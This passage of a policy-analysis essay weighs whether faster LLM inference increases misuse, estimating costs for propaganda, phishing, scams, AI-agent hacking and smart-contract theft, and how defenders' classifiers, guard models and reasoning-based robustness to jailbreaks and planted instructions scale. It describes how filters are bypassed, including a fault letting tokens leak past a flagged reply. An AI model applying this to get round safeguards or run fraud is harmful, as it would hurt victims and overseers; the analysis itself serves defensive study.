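But these are large percentages of small amounts. Dropping review saves six cents a draft, and the speedup then saves another two thirds of a cent. Musser also notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than producing its content. If the accounts cost five cents per post (an invented figure), generation makes up one sixth of the cost of a fully automated campaign, and cutting its price to a third saves 11% of the total.

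Agents also use more tokens. One that reads through a discussion, decides whom to answer and reasons about what to write might generate 20,000 tokens per post instead of 40. At $50 per million tokens, that costs a dollar, so a human writer at 36 cents is cheaper. If the token price falls to a third, the agent costs 33 cents and the propagandist has a reason to switch. Generation then goes from none of the propagandist's content costs to nearly all of them, so each later price cut reduces those costs almost in proportion.

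This is a gap in the argument from small shares, because the formula assumes that attackers keep working the same way when prices change. It is harder to judge how often this matters. A propagandist could already have used a model at 50 cents per million tokens and paid one cent for the same post, if that model was good enough, and for short political posts it very likely is. The gap matters more for work that needs one of the best models and many tokens, where a large bill for generation can be the main reason not to try.

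Attackers may also be slow to act on savings, even large ones. Musser points out that Russian propagandists made little use of faked videos for years after the technology existed. He suggests that ease of use influences them more than technical improvements do. But attackers can get a speedup without deciding to adopt it if it is built into software they already run.

### No new abilities

Another argument is that a speedup doesn't let people do anything they couldn't already do. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), who present *LaCache*, a method for speeding up diffusion language models, write that their work "does not introduce new model capabilities or training data" and conclude that it does not directly increase the risk of misuse beyond what existing models pose.

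A lossless method keeps the probability of each output the same, so the average harm from one request, h, doesn't change. But if people make n harmful requests, the total expected harm is n × h, and losslessness doesn't affect n. The impact statement in *LaCache* also says that lower costs can make large models easier to deploy, which is a reason to expect n to rise.

Much of the speedup in *LaCache* isn't lossless. Exact caching alone makes generation about 3% faster, and adding 8-bit quantisation brings the total speedup to about 1.3 times. Accuracy stayed about the same on mathematics problems but rose from 36% to 40% on one set of programming problems, so the outputs did change. The claim of "no new capabilities" is therefore based on a few benchmarks, none of which included harmful requests.

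The argument is strongest for misuse that needs only one output that the model readily gives. With faster inference, someone who wants one threatening letter gets the same letter a few seconds sooner. The argument is weak when the harm depends on volume, as with a million fake reviews, or when an attacker succeeds only after many failed attempts.

One could defend a broader version by comparing speedups with hardware. A method that triples a machine's throughput gives its owner the same output as two more machines would. An attacker who could have rented those machines only saves money, while one who couldn't afford them gains output they could not otherwise get. So whether a speedup adds an "ability" depends on whether one means the model's abilities or those of a person with a given budget.

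The comparison doesn't hold for latency. An agent often has to finish one step before it can start the next, and extra machines don't shorten such a chain. If a task takes 100,000 tokens in sequence, a model that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 33 minutes, while one that writes 150 needs about 11. An intruder who has 20 minutes before somebody fixes a security flaw can succeed only at the higher speed, even though the model writes the same text at both speeds. Previously, the intruder could have gained this speed only by paying for faster chips or using a smaller, weaker model.

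### If one method were missing

Attackers rarely depend on one particular speedup. When several teams are working on the same problem, publishing a method mainly affects how soon it becomes available. Two groups published speculative decoding within months of each other, so if either had kept it secret, it would have become public almost as soon.

Attackers can also save money by switching to a cheaper model. In a later article, also called *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that open-weight models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. An attacker who hasn't switched to one is unlikely to be waiting for a method that saves 20%.

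In Musser's model, a provider that detects propagandists and closes their accounts raises their costs much less if they have a close substitute for its language model. They lose working time each time this happens. If their only alternative is human writers, good detection can add between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, depending on how reliable the language model is. If they can switch to an open-weight model that works 90% as well, and more than half of the drafts from each model are usable, the added cost is less than $250,000, because beyond that point they switch. By the same logic, withholding a speedup deprives attackers only of its advantage over the next best option.

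The main reply is that small gains add up. If 20 papers each make generation 5% faster and the gains multiply, the result is 2.65 times as fast, although no single 5% gain would matter much to an attacker. This reply still applies if another method would have replaced the one in any given paper, because the replacements are part of the same total.

The experiments in *LaCache* give a small example of how speedups from separate methods combine. On a set of school mathematics problems, the unmodified model took 10.59 seconds per answer. An earlier method that writes more tokens in parallel cut this to 3.52 seconds, and adding *LaCache* cut it to 2.48, which is 4.3 times as fast as the original. On long texts, combining *LaCache* with existing methods reached 40.2 times the original speed, but *LaCache* contributed only a small part of that gain.

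Speedups from different methods sometimes overlap instead of multiplying. On harder mathematics problems, *LaCache* alone cut the time from 9.93 seconds to 6.97. But when the model already used both the parallel method and another that drops unneeded parts of the text, adding *LaCache* cut the time only from 3.05 seconds to 3.03. On short programming problems, the same addition made the model slightly slower. Multiplying the published speedups would therefore overstate what a user gains from combining the methods.

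The total savings from many speedups also depend on how much of an operation's cost is generation. If generation is 2% of the cost, even a hundred speedups can't save more than 2%. If it is 80%, they could eventually allow five times as many operations on the same budget. The argument that small speedups add up is therefore strong when generation is most of the cost and very weak when it is a small share, unless cheaper generation leads the operator to replace people with models.

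An author deciding whether to publish can reasonably ask what would happen otherwise, and for most papers much the same thing would happen slightly later. A funder or government thinking about the whole field has to consider the total effect of all the papers. The argument that someone else would soon publish a similar result is also weaker for a paper with an unusually large gain, or one that no other team was close to finding, than for a paper that improves a popular method by 5%.

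### Limited audiences

Even an unlimited supply of free text might do little harm if nobody reads it. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) make this argument about false and misleading news in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argue that more supply can increase the spread of misinformation only if supply was short before or if people wanted misinformation they couldn't find, and they see no evidence of either. False stories were already abundant, cheap to make and free to read, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. A small, very active group does most of the reading, and its members differ from other users in their strong partisanship or distrust of institutions, not in having better access.

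Language models also don't give people more time to read, and a story has no effect until someone sees it. Simon and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is still the cost of reaching people, which doesn't fall when messages become cheaper to produce. Falsehoods may be better written, but journalists can use the same tools, and reliable news is so much more common that the gain in appeal for misinformation would have to be 20 to 100 times larger than the gain for reliable news to tip the balance.

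Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the subject after a year of major elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they conclude that the large effects many people had predicted for 2024 did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. This is useful evidence because the predictions were made before the elections. But it concerns the models of 2024, and it would not include any campaign that went unnoticed.

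Chen, Kalla and colleagues also had trouble getting people to talk to their chatbot. They offered a dollar for a conversation, and of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 held one in which they made at least two statements. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, if the chatbot were as persuasive as it was in their survey experiments, 57,000 votes. Faster generation would not change these numbers, because the chatbot could already have handled many more conversations than people were willing to have.

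However, a campaign may not need a large audience. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of personalised persuasion by language models, notes that turnout in local council elections is only about 15%, so a few hundred votes could decide some of them. It also says that more efficient inference makes the more capable models cheaper. That could make a small campaign better without making it larger. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with strong news media, and that the effects may be worse elsewhere.

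The argument from limited demand applies least to fraud. A reader has to choose a false news story over everything else on offer, but a scammer writes directly to the victim and can profit from very few people. Simon and colleagues treat scams and identity theft as a separate problem that alarm about misinformation may overshadow. Fraud can also have a high generation share, because failed conversations use up tokens and bring in nothing, so speedups help most with the frauds that fail most often. Suppose each conversation costs 50 cents and collecting the money from each victim without getting caught costs $500. If one conversation in 1,000 succeeds, the scammer spends $500 on tokens per victim, and the generation share is 50%. If one in ten succeeds, it is 1%.

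Long relationships with chatbots are another exception. Simon and colleagues mention chatbots that befriend people online and later feed them misinformation, but they set the idea aside as speculative, which it was in 2023. Chen, Kalla and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them, but say long-term use would be expensive. They paid $3.63 in advertising to start a conversation that cost five cents to run, so generation made up 1.4% of the total. If the person came back every day for a year without further advertising, the conversations would cost $18.25, or 83% of the total. Cutting the price of generation to a third would then lower the total from $21.88 to $9.71. Few people who click on an advertisement would talk to a political chatbot every day for a year, but someone who believes they have found a friend or a partner might.

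## The case that it lowers misuse risk

Defenders also run models to check prompts and replies, look for fraud, test new models and study existing ones. A speedup that helps a scammer generate more messages can therefore also let defenders run more checks. The NeurIPS machine-learning conference's guidance to authors lists better efficiency among possible remedies for harm.

Faster inference helps defenders only if cost limits what they do and the speedup applies to the kind of computing they use. Anthropic's work on one safeguard is good evidence that cost limits defenders. It is less clear whether they gain much from faster generation.

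### What a safeguard costs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters that Anthropic built against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. One filter checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as it is generated and stops it if it looks harmful. In a test on chemical weapons, filters made from a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%, but the filters increased the compute needed for inference by 23.7%.

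*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this extra computation made the system harder to deploy. Its first improvement was to replace the two filters with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, which catches replies written in a code that the prompt sets up. Testers found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the new filter needed one and a half times as much computation.

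Two later changes reduced the computation needed for filtering. First, a small filter checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. Then a probe replaced the small filter. A probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing, so it adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters.

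| System | Cost relative to the older filters | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.019 |
| One filter that reads both | 150% | 0.009 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5% | 0.005 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the cost of the final system at roughly 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4.0.

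So computing costs did hold back a better defence, and lowering them helped. But most of the saving came from redesigning the safeguard. General efficiency work contributed part of it, since an updated model and better serving software cut the cost of running the larger filter to about a third. And once screening adds only 1% to computing costs, there isn't much left to save. A provider could still use the savings from faster inference to run a bigger filter, which should help, because Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters catch more jailbreaks.

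### Reading and writing

A standard guard model processes a conversation and then predicts a single token, "safe" or "unsafe", as Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Reconstructed*. Nearly all of its computation goes into processing the input. Speculative decoding speeds up only the generation of text, so it helps a model that writes scams more than a guard model that checks for them.

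Suppose that generating a reply costs 100 units and screening it costs 5. If a speedup makes only generation three times cheaper, the reply costs 33.3 units and screening still costs 5, so screening rises from 5% to 15% of the generation cost. A method that makes all inference cheaper, such as better chips, leaves it at 5%.

The assumed 5 units lies between Anthropic's two overhead figures, 23.7% for the 2025 filters and 1% for the 2026 system. The same speedup would raise these to 71% and 3%. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, a 500-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt costs 3.5 cents, and having the same model read both again would add 1.5 cents, or 43%. To get down to 5%, the provider needs a guard that costs about a ninth as much per token. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), which measured the tokens that various defences add, also warns that guards can be expensive even when they mostly read.

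Applying the speedup to all 100 units is less realistic, because some of them go to reading the prompt, which the speedup doesn't affect. If reading takes 20 units, the total falls to 46.7 and the overhead rises only to about 11%.

Screening still costs the provider 5 units, and the reply now costs at least 53 units less, so the provider can afford to keep the filter. The higher percentage matters mainly if providers budget for safety as a share of their costs, or if cheaper replies bring in so much traffic that the total screening bill becomes hard to ignore.

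Faster generation can let more text reach the user before a filter that checks the reply as it is generated can stop it. If the filter takes a second to react, the user sees 50 more tokens at 50 tokens a second and 150 at triple that speed. Sharma and colleagues accidentally found a similar problem in their tests. One report seemed to describe a jailbreak that worked on every question, but it depended on a fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged the reply.

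Guards that write out their reasoning before they decide do gain from faster generation. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) measured 170.7% more delay for these guards than for guards that answer at once, or 34.9% more when the reasoning was limited to one sentence. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a guard that writes arguments for both sides before it decides took 0.664 seconds per prompt, against 0.067 for one that doesn't reason. If such a guard spends 5 units of time on reading and 45 on writing, a threefold speedup of writing cuts the total from 50 units to 20, which is nearly the same proportional saving as the generator gets.

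These guards may soon not need to write out their reasoning, though. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a guard to do the intermediate steps in its internal representations instead of in words. It was as accurate as a guard that writes out its reasoning, ran 12.9 times faster and used 22.4 times fewer tokens. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard that takes the same approach but can still write out its reasoning on request.

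Developers can also build a safety check into the speedup itself. *SafeSpec* (2026) adds a small one to a form of speculative decoding and runs a 32-billion-parameter model 2.06 times as fast as normal, compared with 2.14 times for a similar method without the check.

Fraud detection is expensive because the defender has to read everyone's messages. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a scam and each is 500 tokens long. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, writing the scam costs 2.5 cents, while reading all 1,000 messages to find it costs $5. No mail service would pay that, so it would need a much cheaper filter for the first pass. The price of inference limits the defender far more than the attacker here, and a general fall in prices could make checks affordable that currently aren't. But a speedup that applies only to writing lowers the scammer's costs without making detection cheaper.

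### Letting the model reason for longer

Faster inference would also help defenders if longer reasoning makes a model harder to manipulate, because the model could reason more in the same time. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning has this effect in two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They gave the models tasks such as arithmetic or web browsing while an attacker planted text meant to mislead them. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks succeeded less often, and in many cases almost never, even though nobody had trained the models against these attacks.

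This worked when it was clear what counted as breaking the rules, but it did not work reliably for requests for help with wrongdoing, because attackers could often word a request so that answering it wasn't clearly a violation.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with open-weight models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions when it could reason for 100 tokens and about 75% when it could reason for 16,000. That is a large gain, but it took 160 times as many tokens. If each doubling of tokens helps equally, a threefold speedup used for longer reasoning would provide about nine of the 40 percentage points. For harmful requests, longer reasoning made little difference.

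Wu and colleagues disagree with the more optimistic reading of these results because it assumes that attackers can't see the reasoning. Many providers do hide it, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. Every extra token of reasoning gives the model another chance to write something it shouldn't, just as every extra attempt gives an attacker another chance to succeed. When they looked at the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning got longer. They add that the danger depends on what the attacker wants. A leaked password does damage even if it appears only in the reasoning, but a stray line there doesn't help an attacker who needs to change the final answer.

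McDonald, Lei and colleagues later narrowed the claim further in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), pointing out that the benefit fades against stronger attacks. In one of the earlier tests, doctored images fooled a model 46% of the time, and using the maximum amount of reasoning reduced that only to 39%. In the paper's own experiments, extra computation helped most in models that training had already made resistant.

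*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared how four open-weight models handled harmful and harmless requests with reasoning switched on and off. The usual decision to refuse or comply stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, no model got better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Longer reasoning therefore looks useful for protecting someone's AI agent from a malicious web page, but not very useful against a user who asks for help with a crime.

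### Testing and outside scrutiny

Cheaper inference also lets defenders test more. *Incalmo* (2025) presents a system that uses language models to attack computer networks so that their owners can find weaknesses before real attackers do. Its experiments cost at most $15 each, and *Incalmo* argues that the benefits of cheaper testing outweigh the environmental impact. That comparison leaves out attackers, who could use such a system on networks they don't own. At $15 a run, the price of tokens probably isn't what keeps most companies from testing their networks, and someone still has to read the results and fix the problems.

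Cheaper inference makes testing cheaper for developers, but it also increases ordinary use, which reduces the benefit of the extra tests. If a developer runs three times as many test queries before release, but users then send three times as many queries, the tests still cover the same small fraction of the queries the model will receive.

*QLoRA* (2023) makes the argument for outside scrutiny. It introduced a method of fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, that works on a 33-billion-parameter model with one consumer graphics card. The paper concedes that people can abuse fine-tuning, but holds that equal access "will allow for better more independent analysis" than leaving the models with large companies that don't release them for auditing. *AQLoRA* (2026), which introduced a later method of the same kind, is more guarded. It says that access "cuts both ways", since cheaper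 fine-tuning also helps people who want to make a model harmful.

Faster inference could lower misuse risk by making it cheaper to study models for dangerous behavior. A university group that wants to know how often a model gives dangerous answers may need to run it a million times, and the price could decide whether the study happens. However, the findings reduce misuse only if someone acts on them. A company can correct a model it hosts, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the flawed version.

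### When attack and defence both grow

Faster inference could let both attackers and defenders do more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that which side benefits more can change as investment grows. One of their examples is the search for unknown software flaws, where an attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't already found and fixed it.

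Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D. The defender misses a fraction 1 − D/N, so the attacker can expect to end up with

A × (1 − D/N)

usable flaws. With 100 flaws in the program, the numbers come out like this:

- If each side finds 10, the attacker has 10 × 0.9 = 9 usable flaws.
- If each side finds 30, the attacker has 30 × 0.7 = 21.
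- If each side finds 90, the attacker has 90 × 0.1 = 9.
- If each side finds all 100, the attacker has none.

When attacker and defender both triple their effort, the number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses at first more than doubles. Tripling both efforts again brings it back to where it started. The number peaks when each side finds half of the flaws. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker gains from more searching. Later, the defender finds most of the flaws and leaves few for the attacker to use.

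In the model, nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, so in practice the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The two searches are also unrelated in the model. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely if both use the same few AI models. They don't say how close any real program is to the turning point.

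The pattern appears when a defender with enough investment can cover every weak point, and when fully covering a point stops attacks there. Software flaws fit these conditions well. Missile defence probably doesn't, in their view, because each interceptor has some chance of missing and a defender can't deploy enough of them to make up for the misses. If the attacker doubles its missiles and the defender doubles its interceptors, the same fraction gets through, so twice as many missiles hit.

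Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) for later work, but filtering such messages looks more like missile defence than like fixing software, because there is no finite list of scam messages to work through. If a filter misses one scam message in 1,000, 10 get through when 10,000 are sent and 30 get through when 30,000 are sent, even if the mail service triples its screening to keep up. To hold the number at 10, the service has to cut the miss rate to one in 3,000. Cheaper inference might let it afford a larger filter that does this, but only if it lowers the cost of reading messages.

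A person who runs no defence never reaches the turning point, because D is zero in the formula and the attacker keeps all the gains from extra effort. The same is true of a small business that hasn't installed last year's security updates, because flaws the software's maker has already fixed are still open on its machines. Mail services, banks and phone companies can run defences on behalf of such people, even against scammers whose open-weight models nobody monitors, and cheaper inference gives them more reason to do so.

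## Whether the cost of generation limits real misuse

Criminals and propagandists rarely disclose what they spend, so researchers have to estimate how much of a real operation's costs went to generating text. They can work from what they and AI companies have seen of the operation: how much text it produced, how many people worked on it and what else it paid for. These estimates are rough, but the share differs so widely between kinds of misuse that a rough figure is often good enough.

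Nearly all of the evidence concerns people who started using a model, rather than people whose model became faster or cheaper. The effects can differ greatly. Based on published figures for targeted phishing, starting to use a model saves the attacker about a hundred times as much per message as a later two-thirds cut in the model's price.

### Influence operations

DC Weekly, a website belonging to a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected a nearly complete record of its posts before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. Until that September, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and RT. From 20 September, its operators had an OpenAI model rewrite articles instead. The researchers could date the switch because the wording suddenly became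 original, and because some articles still contained the model's notes on its instructions.

Wack and colleagues compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before. It had slowed down in the two months just before the switch, so using those as the baseline would have exaggerated the increase. Individual articles also mixed more topics on average. The researchers used a statistical model to divide each article among 28 topics and calculated the entropy of the mix, which is zero for an article on a single topic and higher for one that covers several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This does not measure how much the articles differ from one another, but the site also began to draw on more varied sources, including Fox News.

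To test persuasion, researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Reading an article from either period made people more likely to agree with its main claim. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

The 2.4-fold increase is weak evidence about the price of text. Before the switch, the site copied its articles at almost no cost, so the model can't have saved it much money on writing. The model let the operators rewrite stories from mainstream outlets with their own slant, and the leaked notes suggest that they also used it to score articles for importance. Wack and colleagues don't know what the site spent. They also had no similar site without AI to compare it with, so they can't rule out that something else changed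 at the same time and caused the increase.

Publishing more articles also doesn't necessarily bring more influence. The site's successes were a dozen or so invented stories that tens of thousands of people repeated on social media, such as one about President Zelenskyy buying luxury yachts. The rewritten news probably served mainly to make the site look real.

Suppose the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each article. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, each article would cost six cents, so rewriting all 22,889 would cost about $1,400. One full-time employee would cost about $7,000 over the same eight months at $5.47 an hour, the middle of Musser's range for propagandists' wages. Generation would then be roughly 16% of the total cost for an operation that paid only for the model and that employee.

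For a larger operation, the cost of tokens is a tiny share of the budget. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who drew up plans for covert campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious had an annual budget of up to $600,000 for work on the ground and online. Publishing at DC Weekly's average rate for a year would use about $2,100 worth of tokens, or 0.3% of that budget.

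Large operations also still employ many people. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 producing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height around the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A decade later, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against critics of the government. According to one report, the campaign had 300 operators in a single province, even though it also ran open-weight models on its own machines. When ChatGPT refused to help plan an attack on the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the operators apparently went ahead without it.

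### Reach

One batch of tweets suggests that the supply of text isn't what limits readership. The Rybar-linked user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. All the tweets cost the same to generate, so the difference in views almost certainly came from the accounts.

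Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that propagandists use Google's models for research, writing and translation, but that none of this has given them "breakthrough capabilities". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank whose operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting its website. Most of the posts got few views. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere. Copying is still good enough for some purposes, and faster inference cannot make generated text cheaper than copying.

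Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (2025) covers Operation Overload, which made 587 pieces of content in eight months, most of them with AI tools. Researchers tracking the campaign attribute the surge in output to consumer tools that are free online. Faster inference could not have saved the operators money on free tools, although it might let the provider offer more for free.

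This evidence has gaps. AI companies report only the campaigns they catch, and they have an interest in describing them as failures. Views are also a poor measure of some harms. The Chinese campaign tried to frighten individual dissidents and get their accounts suspended, which doesn't require an audience. Some campaigns do reach people. One that Anthropic discovered in 2025 ran more than 100 fake accounts and reached tens of thousands of real ones, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

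Lower costs may also increase the number of propagandists without giving any of them a larger audience. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, says AI is cheap enough for many more companies to now sell disinformation campaigns. That is the access effect, but it seems to come from having a model at all, because at six cents an article the price of tokens can't be keeping many companies out.

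### Phishing

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested phishing emails on 101 people, recruited mainly at universities, who had signed up for a study and expected marketing emails. The researchers divided them at random into four groups and counted how many people in each clicked on a link:

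- 12% clicked in a generic spam email, which the researchers had toned down until it got past spam filters.
- 54% clicked in an email that human experts had written to suit the whole group.
- 54% clicked in emails that an AI tool had written for each person after searching the web for information about them.
- 56% clicked in emails from the same tool that a person had checked and, if necessary, corrected.

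Each group had only about 25 people, which is enough to show that the AI emails did much better than the spam, but not that they did exactly as well as the experts' email.

The AI tool cost about four cents per email in model fees. Web domains cost another cent, because spam filters start to block a domain after about 100 emails and a new one costs about a dollar. Heiding and colleagues' economic model also includes one minute of a person's time per email. At the average Russian wage, which they put at $5.47 an hour, that minute costs nine cents and model fees make up 28% of the total. At the average American wage, the minute costs 58 cents and model fees make up 6%. If nobody spends any time on the emails, model fees make up 80%.

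Without the tool, researching a target and writing the email took the researchers about 34 minutes, which would cost about $3.10 at the Russian wage. The tool reduces the cost of an email to 14 cents. Cutting the model's price to a third would reduce it further, to 11.5 cents.

That second saving is 19% of the remaining cost, which sounds significant, but the cost may not be what limits the number of emails. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful phishing attack earns $136. They had no good data on how often a click leads to money, so they borrowed the median rate at which clicks turn into sales in legitimate marketing, 2.35%. On these assumptions the average email earns

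0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72,

or about twelve times what it costs. A threefold price cut raises the profit per email from $1.58 to $1.60. Few people who had passed up the first would change their minds for the second.

The result is similar if the attacker first has to build the tool. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this would take 260 hours of work, worth $16,120, which the attacker would recover after 10,213 emails. If the model's price were cut to a third, the attacker would recover it after about 10,040. If only 0.6% of clicks led to money, the lowest rate they consider, the same price cut would reduce the number of emails from 54,123 to about 49,700.

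These profit estimates are probably too high. The calculation leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, and strangers are less likely to click than volunteers who are expecting an email. With 2.35% of clicks leading to money, the attacker breaks even if 4.4% of recipients click, or 3.6% after the price cut. Only campaigns with click rates between these two would become profitable because of the speedup.

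Earlier studies suggest that when tokens get cheaper, some attackers may send better phishing emails instead of more of them. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) estimated that Claude could write 1,000 personalised emails for $10, or one cent each. The tool from 2024 cost four times as much per email, even though token prices had fallen, presumably because it also researched each target. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) put an ordinary phishing attempt at 25 cents and a fully automated, personalised one at 34 cents, and argued that the higher success rate could justify the difference.

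Crime statistics don't settle whether the cost of generation limits misuse. The FBI received about 115,000 reports of phishing in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, so other causes must account for much of the increase.

### Scams that depend on conversation

OpenAI's report from February 2026 also describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which criminals divided the work between models and people. The scammers bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a receptionist answered the first messages and sent the men on to Telegram. There the scammers combined further automation with human staff, who used ChatGPT to write and translate. They had separate departments for finding victims, receiving them and supervising the work. Their messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in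 thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

Suppose a worker earns $5.47 an hour and handles ten targets in an eight-hour day. Labour then costs $4.38 per target per day. Generating 5,000 tokens of messages costs another 25 cents at GPT-6 Astra's price, about 5% of the total. Including advertising costs would make that share smaller. The wage and workload are guesses, and lower wages would raise the share.

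Cutting the price of tokens to a third would reduce the scammers' total costs by less than 4%. Replacing all the staff with a model would save far more, but they could have done that at current prices. They had already automated the first contact and some of the work on Telegram, so something other than the price of tokens probably kept them from automating the rest. They may have thought that people were better at getting victims to pay, or that a model would refuse to do it.

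### Computer intrusion

Breaking into computer systems with an AI agent takes far more tokens than generating propaganda or phishing emails. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much the extra tokens help by giving agents simulated hacking tasks with different token limits. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), about 8% of the tasks were too hard for agents with 10 million tokens but not for agents with 50 million.

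The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In one of AISI's examples, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the price per token fell to a third, the same money would pay for three times as many tokens. That is about 1.6 doublings, which would add between eight and nine points.

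AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the same effect by the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Assuming a power law between those two points, tripling the token budget roughly doubles the task length. This is the best evidence that cheaper tokens could make the same model more dangerous when used by someone with a fixed amount to spend, and AISI expects falling prices to give more people access to such abilities.

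The gains depend on the agent being able to check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works. On a set of health questions, where the agent couldn't check its answers, extra tokens soon stopped helping. The results therefore don't apply to propaganda, where an agent has no quick way to tell whether it has persuaded anyone.

These tests also don't show that price is holding attackers back today. The limits in the tests were set by AISI, not by the agents' running costs. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which most people with the skills to use such an agent could afford. Price matters more for attacks on many targets and for longer attacks, since AISI estimates that a week of human work can take an agent billions of tokens.

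An attacker who wants to save money can also choose a cheaper model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares the cost of attacking a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro; the last two are open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did less well. On shorter tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, a 45-fold difference that is much larger than the saving from a threefold speedup.

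A real intrusion has other costs, including the time of the person who chooses the target and decides what to do with the stolen data. If that person spends two hours on each target and could earn $62 an hour elsewhere, generation makes up 41% of the cost with Opus 4.5 and 1% with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The $62 is the wage Heiding and colleagues use for a machine-learning engineer. These estimates leave out the costs of servers, money laundering and failed attempts.

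### Theft from smart contracts

When an AI agent both finds a flaw and uses it to take money, generation can be almost the entire cost of the attack. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and someone who finds a flaw in one can sometimes empty it. In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, ran a GPT-5 agent once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. They used a simulated copy of the blockchain, so the agent couldn't take real money.

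The whole search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two contracts it could steal from, at a cost of $1,738 each. They yielded $1,847 each on average, which left an average profit of $109 each.

Cutting the price to a third would lower the cost of each find to $579 and raise the profit to $1,268, almost twelve times the current figure. Searching contracts that hold less money would also become worthwhile. The repeated-attempts argument for extra misuse applies well here because nearly every attempt fails, the attacker doesn't care which contract it robs, and success is easy to recognise.

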